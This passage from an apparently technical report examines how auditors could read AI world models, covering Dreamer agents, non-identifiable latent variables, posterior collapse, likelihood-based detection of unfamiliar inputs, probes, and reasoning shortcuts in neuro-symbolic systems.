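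People designed those systems, though, and named the parts as they went. Wentworth replied that even then variables drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary software bugs are examples of this. The harder case is a large model learned from data. One commenter who works on probabilistic programming distinguished readable structure from readable names. Researchers can often get readable structure by restricting which programs the search may produce, and language models might then supply the names. Automatic programming was in its infancy when the commenter wrote this, and language models have since become much better at writing code.

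Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this would be enough for a model of everything. In his comment on Wentworth's post, he supposes that a task needs N unlabelled parameters with deep learning and a smaller number, M, with probabilistic programming. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to understand. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, it may still be easier in some technical sense, but nobody will understand either. According to a further reply, M may not be much smaller than N, because probabilistic models need far fewer parameters only when people already understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn.

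Even a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, becomes hard to interpret with thousands or millions of correlated inputs, as KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) points out. If someone adds a better predictor, such as blood glucose, weight shifts to it from the other inputs, and an input that should count in favour of a diagnosis may end up with a negative weight.

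An auditor's workload grows faster than the number of parts. In the bridge program, lowering only the prior from 0.2 to 0.18, or only the slip rate on ice from 0.3 to 0.29, does not change the robot's choice. Making both changes lowers the chance of a slip to 0.196, and the robot crosses. An auditor who checks one number at a time would miss this. Five numbers make ten pairs, while a thousand make 499,500. Checking the larger set at a minute per pair would take one person about four working years, not counting combinations of three or more.

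Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asks whether the source code of a general AI would contain facts such as that tyres are usually black. He argues that such code would be too long for anyone to understand, because there are many types of tyre, some are not black, and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. If people leave such facts out of the code, the system has to learn them from data, and nobody has labelled what it learns. In April 2025, a newcomer to the forum asked *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, and one reply linked to Wentworth's post, which writers there were still citing in May 2026.

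An auditor could deal with a large model by reading only the parts a decision depends on. A prediction about ice on a footbridge doesn't depend on tyres, and the code of a probabilistic program shows which variables feed into which. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a similar point about neural networks in a comment on Krueger's essay. He wrote that we don't need to understand how a language model chooses between "is" and "was" to get some evidence of whether it is lying, but Krueger replied that we probably do.

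Selective reading works less well the more the parts of the world affect each other. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* imagines an AI that plays chess and argues with people. If these tasks are separate, it can use two separate models. If its chess opponent is also the person it is arguing with, a heated argument may affect the chess and a lost game may affect the argument, so predicting either requires information about both. The post uses this example to explain why capable agents would develop a single connected world model. In such a model, the part relevant to one prediction could be most of the model, though it stays small for a robot with one bridge to cross. The argument from scale seems to me the strongest of the objections for a general-purpose agent, and no one has yet built the readable model that would answer it.

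### When the concepts differ

So far the auditor has wanted to know whether a variable represents ice, but a learned model may have no variable for ice. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, treats the human and the machine as each reasoning with a Bayesian network, but with different variables.

Suppose the robot has learned to classify the surface of the bridge by its grip, which is good, medium or poor. Poor grip always means thick ice, and good grip means there is none. Medium grip can come from thin ice or from wet leaves, and the robot has never needed to tell them apart because they are equally slippery. After an alarm it assigns 0.4 to poor grip, 0.5 to medium and 0.1 to good. The owner asks how likely ice is:

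| Share of medium-grip nights with thin ice | Probability of ice |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Half | 0.65 |
| All | 0.90 |

The robot's model does not contain this share, so even a careful reading of it won't answer the question. The probabilities for grip may be accurate, and they may predict slips better than the owner could. Translating them into a belief about ice requires a second model of how grip, ice and leaves are related, which an auditor would also have to check. The owner could instead require the robot to use `ice` as a variable. That would make the model easier to read, but its predictions may be worse if it has no variable for leaves.

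*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* takes an optimistic view based on the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which efficient concepts are largely features of the world. Different learners should therefore arrive at the same concepts, and people should recognise them. The post adds that an agent's planner must be able to use any concept in its world model, which should push all the concepts towards a common format. Researchers who worked out that format could then read the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time.

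The post itself reports evidence that language models may lack a unified world model. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower as if that were its location. But when they asked about Rome, the model did not mention the tower, although it should have if it stored its facts about Rome in one place. The post suggests that a unified world model may appear only in more capable systems, or that researchers had not yet learned to detect one. Either might be true, but an auditor can't rely on either. It will take experiments on neural perception to find out how often variables acquire the wrong meaning in training.

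### The smallest world model

Compressing a world model that is too large to audit can make it harder to understand, as Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) prove in *AI in a vat*. They consider a simulated world in which an operator tests an agent before release. The agent interacts with the world only through its actions and their outcomes, so the only thing that matters to it is how probable each sequence of outcomes is given each sequence of actions. They call these probabilities, taken together, an interface. Many different world models can produce the same interface, and the agent can't tell them apart.

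These world models are machines with hidden states. At each step, the machine receives an action, produces an outcome and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. The obvious way to shrink such a model is to merge states that behave alike. If a model of the bridge has separate states for red and green railings, and the colour affects neither the alarm nor the slips, merging each red state with its green counterpart halves the number of states without changing any prediction.

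Merging does not always reach the smallest model. Imagine a game in which the agent pulls one of four levers, sees one of four lights, and starts again. The machine has to remember which lever the agent pulled, because the lever determines the chances of each light:

| Lever | Light A | Light B | Light C | Light D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
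| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No two rows are the same, so no rows can be merged, and a machine with ordinary probabilities needs more than three states. But the fourth row equals the first plus the second minus the third, so a machine with three states can represent the situation after lever 4 by giving its states weights of 1, 1 and −1. The weights sum to 1, as probabilities do, and the predictions for all four lights are correct.

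Rosas and colleagues call such weights quasi-probabilities. They show that if no state's row of probabilities, taken over all possible sequences, is a weighted sum of the other rows, then no smaller ordinary model produces the same interface. If a row is such a sum, a model that allows quasi-probabilities can always be made smaller, and efficient algorithms exist for doing this. Nobody can read a weight of −1 as a degree of belief, though, or simulate the machine's path through its states. An auditor can still check the predictions from outside, but the hidden states no longer describe conditions the world could be in.

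The theorem is about the number of hidden states, not the length of the program. A page of code can define a model with more than a million states, so the result doesn't rule out a world model that is both short and readable. But it means an auditor shouldn't assume the version with the fewest states is the easiest to understand.

The outlook is better for models whose state contains only information from the past, the kind an agent could maintain while it acts. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging equivalent states always reduces such models to the same smallest one, called the ε-transducer. It groups all histories that lead to the same predictions. Operators can use it to work out what an agent could learn from its interface, then test how much of that a particular agent has learned.

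In the bridge example, each night is independent of the last, so this model only needs to store whether the alarm has sounded tonight. Both versions of the program with random names reduce to it, although they differ about ice. The reduced model has no variable for ice. The robot doesn't need one, but an overseer deciding whether to salt the bridge does. Two parties with different concepts could likewise agree on every prediction and still disagree about what is there.

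The smallest predictive model can also be larger than the original program. If ice can last from one night to the next, each history of alarms may imply a different probability of ice, and the predictive model may need a separate state for each. The original program still needs only two values for its hidden variable.

Auditors also want to trace bad outcomes back to their causes. In the original bridge program, the probability that there was ice is 0.99 if the alarm sounded and the robot slipped. Rosas and colleagues ask when someone can run a whole world model backwards like this, one step at a time, from an undesirable state to the events that led to it. This is possible only if the previous state, given the next one, depends on the action taken at that step and on no other action. Models without actions always meet this condition. When a model with actions fails it, an auditor can still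 compute the probability of each starting state from the full record of actions and outcomes, but these backward beliefs may not be enough to reproduce the interface.

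## Neural networks as parts of the world model

An auditor can list the variables in the bridge program because people chose them. Few people could write down by hand how a street scene produces each pixel of a camera image, so researchers usually let neural networks supply the distributions for data like these. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (Dieng, 2020) describes probabilistic models with a hand-built structure as interpretable and calibrated but often too rigid for images and language, and neural networks as flexible but neither interpretable nor calibrated. Dieng hoped to get the advantages of both by putting neural networks inside models with latent variables. The Dreamer agents have a world model of this kind, which we can write as a probabilistic program.

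### Dreamer as a program

Dreamer learns a world model from experience and learns to act by practising in sequences that the model generates. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, reported that the third version, DreamerV3, handled over 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. That result is old by AI standards, but researchers were still using DreamerV3 as a test case in 2026. Without the parts that predict rewards and the ends of episodes, its world model looks like this:

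```
def world(actions, images):
    h, z = start_h, start_z
    for action, image in zip(actions, images):
        h = memory_net(h, z, action)
        z = sample(Categorical(prior_net(h)))
        observe(Normal(image_net(h, z), 1), image)
    return h, z
```

The memory `h` is a list of numbers that a network updates at each step without adding any randomness. The latent variable `z` is a set of categorical variables, each of which takes one of several values. `prior_net` gives the probabilities of the next `z` before the agent sees the next image, and `image_net` decodes `h` and `z` into a predicted image. Training scores this prediction by squared error, which corresponds to a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The guide runs the same loop but looks at the new image before it draws `z`:

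```
z = sample(Categorical(encoder_net(h, image)))
```

Every random choice has an explicit distribution, as in the bridge program. But `z` is a single name for many unnamed variables, whose meanings depend entirely on the networks. The code is seven lines long, while the agents in the paper's scaling tests had 12 million to 400 million parameters.

### How the training loss departs from the lower bound

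If DreamerV3 maximised the evidence lower bound, its encoder would be an ordinary variational approximation to the posterior. At each step it would minimise

image error + divergence from encoder to prior

Hafner and colleagues changed the second term in three ways:

- The loss includes the divergence twice. One copy, with a weight of 1, moves the prior towards the encoder. The other, with a weight of 0.1, moves the encoder towards the prior.
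- Neither copy has any effect while the divergence is below 1 nat, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Researchers call this allowance free bits.
- Both distributions mix 99% of the network's output with 1% of a uniform distribution, so neither can become completely certain.

Training an encoder for the bridge shows how this affects a belief. Suppose `z` has only two values, ice and no ice, and the alarm replaces the image. We train only the encoder and keep the prior and the alarm's error rates at their original values.

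| Loss for the encoder | Its probability of ice after an alarm |
|---|---|
| Evidence lower bound | 0.69 |
| With free bits | 0.86 |
| With free bits and a weight of 0.1 | 0.999999999 |
| With the 1% uniform mixture as well | 0.995 |

The weight of 0.1 has the largest effect. It makes the best encoder proportional to the prior times the tenth power of the likelihood, as if ten independent alarms had sounded. A tempered posterior instead raises the likelihood to a power below one, which gives the evidence less weight.

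The distortion could be much smaller in a real Dreamer agent, because the decoder and the prior learn at the same time as the encoder, and the variance of the decoder's image noise is fixed at an arbitrary value. With a squared-error loss, dividing the weight of the divergence by ten has the same effect on the encoder as dividing that variance by ten. If the stated variance was too large, the encoder may end up closer to the right belief. But an auditor who relied on the stated variance would then compare the encoder with the posterior of the wrong model.

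The changes also help the agent. When Hafner and colleagues removed their stabilising techniques one at a time, performance fell most without the modified divergence. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to keep this loss, even though it makes the encoder harder to interpret as a posterior.

The model also loses information between steps, because `memory_net` receives one draw of `z` rather than its probabilities. If the encoder gives ice a probability of 0.69 but the draw is "no ice", the next step starts from "no ice". Running many copies of the model would show some of the missing uncertainty. DreamerV3 also computes gradients with a straight-through estimator, which treats the discrete draw as if it varied smoothly with its probabilities. The gradients are therefore approximate and, in general, biased.

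### Newer world models state fewer distributions

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which works differently. One network, the tokenizer, compresses each video frame into a set of numbers. During training, it reconstructs frames that are missing up to 90% of their patches. A second network uses the earlier frames and the actions to predict the numbers for the next frame, turning random noise into a prediction in four passes.

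The training losses for these two networks measure reconstruction and prediction errors and include no term for the divergence between an encoder and a prior. The tokenizer returns one set of numbers for a frame instead of a distribution over latent variables. Uncertainty about the future comes only from the starting noise. The model doesn't store the probability that a simulated player falls into lava, but an auditor can estimate it by running the model 1,000 times from the same point and counting how often the player falls in.

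Other recent designs drop the decoder. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two 2026 variants that learn without reconstructing images. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's output for the next image, and R2-Dreamer matches the current latent state to the encoder's output for the current image. TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which also have no decoder, predict a single point in latent space.

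| Model | Latent state, given the image | Next latent state | Image, given the latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | distribution | distribution | distribution with a fixed spread |
| NE-Dreamer, R2-Dreamer | distribution | distribution | none |
| Dreamer 4 | one value | samples | one image |
| TD-MPC2, LeWM | one value | one value | none |

Without a decoder, the model gives no likelihood for an image, so Bayes' rule can't be used to get a posterior over latents given that image. The encoder may still output probabilities, but an auditor has no model posterior to compare them with. The auditor also can't compute importance weights or k-hat, because both need the likelihood.

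These omissions have not held back performance. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after training only on recorded data, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It substantially outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that had used 100 times as much data.

### Why the latents have no fixed meaning

With the bridge program, changing five numbers gave the variable `ice` another meaning without affecting any prediction. In a model with a neural decoder, the alternatives are endless. Suppose the latent vector z has a standard normal prior, and a decoder g turns it into the distribution of an image x. The proof takes four steps:

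1. Choose any rotation R. Define new latents w = Rz and a new decoder k(w) = g(R⁻¹w), which undoes the rotation before decoding.
2. The standard normal density depends only on the length of a vector. Rotation preserves length, so w also has a standard normal prior.
3. For every matching pair of z and w, k(w) = g(z). Both decoders therefore give the same distribution of images.
4. Averaging over the prior gives the same overall distribution of x in both models, so no set of images can favour one over the other.

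For example, suppose latent a tracks the thickness of ice and latent b tracks daylight. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (b − a)/√2. An auditor sees c rise when the ice thickens and also when daylight increases. The new decoder recovers the thickness as (c − d)/√2, so the model predicts exactly as well as before.

DreamerV3's latent variables are categorical, so their values can swap labels, although they can't be rotated. If values 3 and 7 of a latent variable are swapped, and the networks swap the corresponding inputs and outputs, nothing observable changes. Two training runs could therefore use different codes for the same situation.

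Extra information can break the tie, and Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, cite work that uses auxiliary data to do this. In the bridge example, the auxiliary data could be a thermometer reading or a record of which nights were icy. They also cite work on how the choice of guide can help. A guide that treats the latents as independent tends to fit some rotations better than others, but this difference comes from the approximation rather than from evidence about the world.

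### Posterior collapse

A latent variable can also carry no information. In posterior collapse, the latents have the same probabilities after the observations as before. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the likelihood of the data is the same for every value of the latents. The proof follows from Bayes' rule, since multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives back the prior if and only if the likelihood is constant.

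Suppose training replaces the alarm's two error rates with a single number, so that the alarm sounds with probability 0.26 whether or not there is ice. This model matches the overall frequency of alarms as well as the original does, but the probability of ice stays at 0.2 after an alarm. That is the correct posterior for the new model, so simulation-based calibration would find no error in the inference.

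Wang and colleagues show that collapse can occur even with exact inference, although people often blame it on neural networks or variational inference. An overly simple guide can also cause it. In one of their examples, 5,000 data points come from two well-separated clusters, and a latent variable represents which cluster each point belongs to. Two settings of the model fit the data equally well. In the first, each fitted cluster matches a real one. In the second, both fitted clusters cover the whole dataset, so every point has a probability of 1/2 of belonging to each. The second setting is possible because a flexible decoder can reproduce the data without using the latent variable.

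Wang and colleagues propose restricting the decoder so that different latent values always give different distributions of data. This prevents exact collapse, though it doesn't determine what the values stand for. Dreamer's free bits protect against a similar failure, in which the latents become easy to predict but contain too little information about the images. The two Dreamer variants without decoders need their own safeguard, a loss term that discourages different features from carrying the same information.

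### Ignorance that one network cannot express

If a door in a game leads to a random room, DreamerV3's `prior_net` can give each room a probability. It can do the same when the room is fixed but the agent has not seen it yet, so an auditor can't tell from the probabilities alone whether looking behind the door would remove the uncertainty.

A single trained network also lacks the uncertainty about parameters that the Beta priors represented for the bridge. It may output the same slip rate of 0.3 whether it was trained on 10 icy crossings or 1,000.

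A common remedy is an ensemble, which is a group of networks with the same task but different starting weights or training data. The spread of their predictions is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. Here is how five networks might respond to a familiar icy bridge and to a new metal one:

| Bridge | Slip rates from the five networks | Average | Epistemic share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
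| Familiar | 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.02% |
| Metal | 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.30 | 14% |

The last column splits the variance the same way as the Beta example. The robot now has a reason to be careful on the metal bridge, even though the average is the same. But networks with similar designs and data can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When they disagree, the robot can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the cause is the metal, the lighting or a scratch on the lens.

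A Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution over its weights. Baudart and colleagues write one as a probabilistic program for recognising handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and 10 outputs, so the program has 814,090 latent variables, each with a standard normal prior. Drawing every weight from the approximate posterior produces one network, and repeating this gives an ensemble that can classify each image by vote.

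This program represents much more uncertainty than an ordinary classifier, but an auditor can learn little from the individual variables. Chang (2021) writes in *Bayesian Neural Networks* that the weights "have no intuitive interpretation". They also aren't identifiable, because swapping any two hidden units along with their weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The spread of the votes is easier to use. It can show uncertainty about whether a digit is a 4 or a 9, but not which gap in the network's knowledge is responsible.

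Inference is also difficult at this scale. Chang considers sampling methods too slow for large networks. Practitioners generally use variational inference instead, often with a guide that treats the weights as independent. Such a guide only doubles the number of parameters, whereas one with a covariance for every pair of weights in the digit classifier would need about 331 billion numbers. The independent guide can be badly overconfident between separate clusters of training data. A robot trained at −15°C and at +10°C might be overconfident at 0°C, when ice is hard to predict. Chang recommends giving only the last few layers probabilistic weights. This makes training easier, but it leaves out uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

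Reports of such uncertainty also use inconsistent terms. *Probabilistic Deep Learning with Probabilistic Neural Networks and Deep Probabilistic Models* (Chang, 2021) counts both noise and unfamiliar inputs as "data uncertainty". This report treats unfamiliarity as epistemic because more data would reduce it.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

A model that gives each image a likelihood seems to offer a simpler warning of ignorance, because the agent could slow down or ask for help whenever the likelihood is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. The results are in bits per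 colour value, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood:

| Training data | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model gave house numbers a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high as it gave new pictures of the kind it had trained on. Outliers did not explain the result, and stopping training earlier would not have prevented it. Variational autoencoders, which pair a neural decoder with a neural guide, behaved the same way, as did models that generate an image one pixel at a time. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles the higher density.

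Part of the explanation is that the most probable single image can be very unlike a typical one. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at zero, but nearly every draw lies about 55 units away from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes checking whether the likelihoods of new inputs are typical of those for familiar data. This test flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. It detected the unfamiliar images in several, but not all, of the difficult cases from 2018. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is particularly common when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

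These experiments used small image models, not agents, but Nalisnick and colleagues listed reinforcement learning with world models among the uses that need accurate densities. If frost covered the robot's camera, the image would become simpler, and an alarm based on likelihood might not go off even though the robot could see nothing. Models without a decoder don't provide an image likelihood to test.

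### What probes can recover

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have an answer to the missing names, which is to look for familiar variables after training. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that predicts a known quantity from a network's internal numbers. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied linear probes to two world models trained on Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts later tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise. The best scores for Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, were:

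| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The ball results are evidence that the models organise information in a useful way, since a linear probe could not find the ball in the raw pixels. The near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score show much less, because the pixels did just as well. But a score of 0.58 for the ball's height means the typical error is still about 65% of the normal variation. Both models did better in Pong, a simpler game, with scores of at least 0.95 for the ball.

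Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the information the probes found, by shifting its internal numbers in the direction that a probe associated with a quantity. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is consistent with IRIS using these directions, but a large enough shift in almost any direction would disturb a network, so a comparison with random directions would be a stronger test. In other experiments, which looked for parts with particular roles, some attention heads (the transformer components that select which tokens to use) concentrated on particular regions of the screen, including those with game objects.

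A model can contain the right variables and still predict their future badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show this by adding noise to the predictions of an otherwise perfect simulator. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly, while an agent that planned with the simulator did worse. They therefore also test whether a model's prediction of its future latent state matches the latent state it infers when that future arrives. On CartPole, a task in which a cart must swing up and balance a pole, the agreement after ten steps was:

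| Model | Given exact positions and speeds | Given images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the networks that choose actions may compensate for errors in the world model, or that training on rewards permits shortcuts. LeWM, which learns its world model without rewards, predicted its own latent states far better from images than from exact positions and speeds, but it scored only 151 on the task with images and 757 with positions and speeds. A high score is therefore not evidence that the world model is accurate, and accuracy over ten steps is not enough for a task that requires longer plans.

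Velocity was the main quantity that the models failed to capture. Across the study's three tasks, probes usually recovered positions with 0–7% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers, compared with 3–22% for velocities. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities at the start raised its agreement on CartPole from 29.6% to 80.8%, but this did not help DreamerV3. Missing information was only part of the problem, since LeWM also failed when the exact state was scrambled by two layers of a reversible transformation, which left all the information it needed in the input. It could cope with one layer. All three tasks are simple and have no randomness, so the study provides counterexamples rather than an estimate of how often world models fail.

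Because these tests involved no randomness, they also provide little evidence about uncertainty. Both studies measured how close a probe's single estimate was to the truth. To learn how sure a model is about the ball's height, an auditor could sample many latent states for the same moment, apply the probe to each, and check the spread of estimates against the real heights. This would turn probabilities over unnamed latent variables into a belief about a named one, though errors in the probe would add to the spread.

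Each such probe needs labelled examples. Zhang took the ball's position from the game's memory, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider took speeds from a simulator. A delivery robot's developers would have to measure ice on real bridges, and would do so only if they had already thought of ice. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a safety case depends on things often missing from a learned world model, such as the conditions under which engineers tested it and the limits of safe operation. A car might need to recognise both that visibility has fallen and that its tests no longer cover the road ahead. A probe could estimate visibility, but engineers would still have to provide the limit and connect it to the car's decisions.

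## Neural perception that feeds named variables

Developers can name the variables first and train a neural network to estimate their values, instead of searching a trained network for familiar variables. The network turns an image into probabilities for named facts, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, and a readable program computes an answer from them. Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic. An auditor can read the names and the rules, but the network determines what each name stands for, and developers often train it only on whether the final answers are right.

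### How DeepProbLog learns facts from answers

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, added neural networks to ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities. One of their examples is a game with two coins and an urn. The player flips both coins, draws a ball, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. The system gets images of the coins and the result of each game, but nobody tells it which images show heads. In simplified Python, the program is:

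```
def game(image1, image2):
    heads1 = sample(Bernoulli(coin_net(image1)))
    heads2 = sample(Bernoulli(coin_net(image2)))
    red = sample(Bernoulli(share))
    return heads1 or heads2 or red
```

Here `coin_net` is a neural network and `share` is the proportion of red balls, which the system also has to learn. Suppose the network gives the first coin a 0.9 probability of heads and the second 0.2, and `share` is currently 0.5. The player loses only with two tails and a blue ball, so the probability of a win is

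1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96

The first coin affects the result only if the second shows tails and the ball is blue, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This is also the gradient of the win probability with respect to the first coin's probability of heads. The gradient is 0.05 for the second coin and 0.08 for the ball.

Training raises the logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the actual result. After a win, the slope of this logarithm with respect to the first coin's probability of heads is 0.4/0.96, or about 0.42, so training raises that probability slightly. After a loss, the slope is −0.4/0.04 = −10, so training lowers it much more strongly. Backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks, then uses this slope to adjust the weights of `coin_net`. DeepProbLog computes these slopes by enumerating the possible combinations of facts instead of sampling them.

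A lost game works almost like a label, because only one combination of facts explains it. But wins and losses don't determine every probability. Suppose half the balls are red. A network that gives each tails image a 0.1 chance of being heads, combined with a `share` of 0.383, predicts a loss after two tails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.617 = 0.5, which is correct. It also correctly predicts a win with probability 1 whenever there is a head. An auditor would read from `share` that 38% of the balls are red, and no number of games would reveal the error.

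In Manhaeve and colleagues' main experiment, DeepProbLog learned to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. It predicted sums better than an ordinary neural network and, after a small change to the rules, could add three-digit numbers without more training. These results are from 2018, but researchers still use the digit task to study what such networks learn.

### Right answers from wrong facts

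The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network reads the bits from images, a program computes their exclusive-or, and training rewards only the result. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the result is still right for all four pairs. This network fits the training data as well as the correct one, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The random names in the bridge program had the same identifiability problem.

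In their survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025, updated August 2026), Marconato, Morettin and colleagues discuss this as a reasoning shortcut, where a model reaches correct final answers through named variables that carry the wrong meanings. They also count the shortcuts for a network that reads both bits together. Such a network could map the four pairs to pairs in 4⁴ = 256 ways. Each pair has two possible readings with the right exclusive-or, so 2⁴ = 16 of these mappings always give the right answer. One is the correct reading and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the same network has to read each bit separately, the only shortcut left is the flip.

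The standard example with higher stakes is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights gets every stop right. Now suppose engineers put the same network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road:

| In the road | Fact reported | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | red light | stops, correctly | goes, correctly |
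| Pedestrian | red light | stops, correctly | goes, wrongly |
| Neither | neither | goes, correctly | goes, correctly |

Even before the rule changes, the car's explanations are wrong, because it reports a red light when it stops for a pedestrian. A formal proof that the car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true would not guarantee that it stops for real pedestrians.

Such tasks can have a huge number of shortcuts. If the program also has a variable for a green light, there are eight combinations of facts. Under the survey's version of the rule, the car can go in one of them and must stop in the other seven. The same counting gives 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts, even if the training data include all eight combinations.

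### How often training finds a shortcut

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested DeepProbLog and two other neuro-symbolic methods. One task was to predict whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. The training data covered every combination. For each method, the researchers collected 30 models that fitted the data almost perfectly and checked how many had learned a shortcut:

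| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, with each input read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result of zero for bits depends on using three of them. A network that flips all three bits changes whether the number of 1s is odd, so it gets the answer wrong. With two bits, flipping both would leave the answer correct.

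In another test, separate reading also failed when the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, with both digits even or both odd. This let networks confuse even digits with odd ones, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. The three methods had F1 scores between 85 and 99 for the sums but below 1 for the digits. F1 penalises both missed cases and false detections, and here runs from 0 to 100.

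Their most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no facts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog's F1 scores were:

| Training | Actions | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With an entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With labels for the facts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The entropy penalty encourages the network to use all the values of a variable. A network trained only on fact labels scored 60.3 on facts, so not all errors about facts are shortcuts. But the model trained on actions alone scored about 21 points lower, and for some actions it reported the same set of facts in every scene. Training with fact labels also lowered the score on actions by about three points, so a developer who cares only about actions has a reason to leave them out.

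### When answers settle the meanings

Shortcuts are impossible if each answer follows from only one combination of facts and the training data cover all the combinations. For two bits a and b, each value of 2a + b comes from only one combination, but three combinations make "a or b" true.

A weaker condition is enough if the same network processes each input separately. According to a theorem reported in the survey, when all the inputs share the same value, each possible value must give a different answer. Sums of two digits meet this condition because two equal digits add up to twice the digit, but exclusive-or does not, because 00 and 11 both give 0. If the condition holds for k inputs and the error rate for answers is small enough, the error rate for facts is at most a constant times the kth root of the error rate for answers. For two digits, reducing the answer error rate by a factor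 of 100 therefore lowers the bound on the fact error rate only by a factor of 10.

Whether a network learns to read digits correctly from their sums depends on the training examples as well as the rule. Suppose the only examples are 4 and 5, with a sum of 9, and 3 and 2, with a sum of 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding two more examples, 5 and 5 with a sum of 10 and 5 and 3 with a sum of 8, rules out every such misreading. The two 5s must each be read as 5, so the 3 in the sum of 8 must be read as 3, and the first two examples then determine 4 and 2.

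Developers can check some of this before training. The 2024 tool countrss estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether exactly one reading satisfies the constraints, and traces shortcuts to symmetries in those constraints. For example, if the program keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum of two digits by 4, a network can add 2 to each digit without changing the answer.

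### Labels, extra tasks and reconstruction

In the 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues tried several remedies on the lopsided digit pairs. These are the F1 scores for the digits:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
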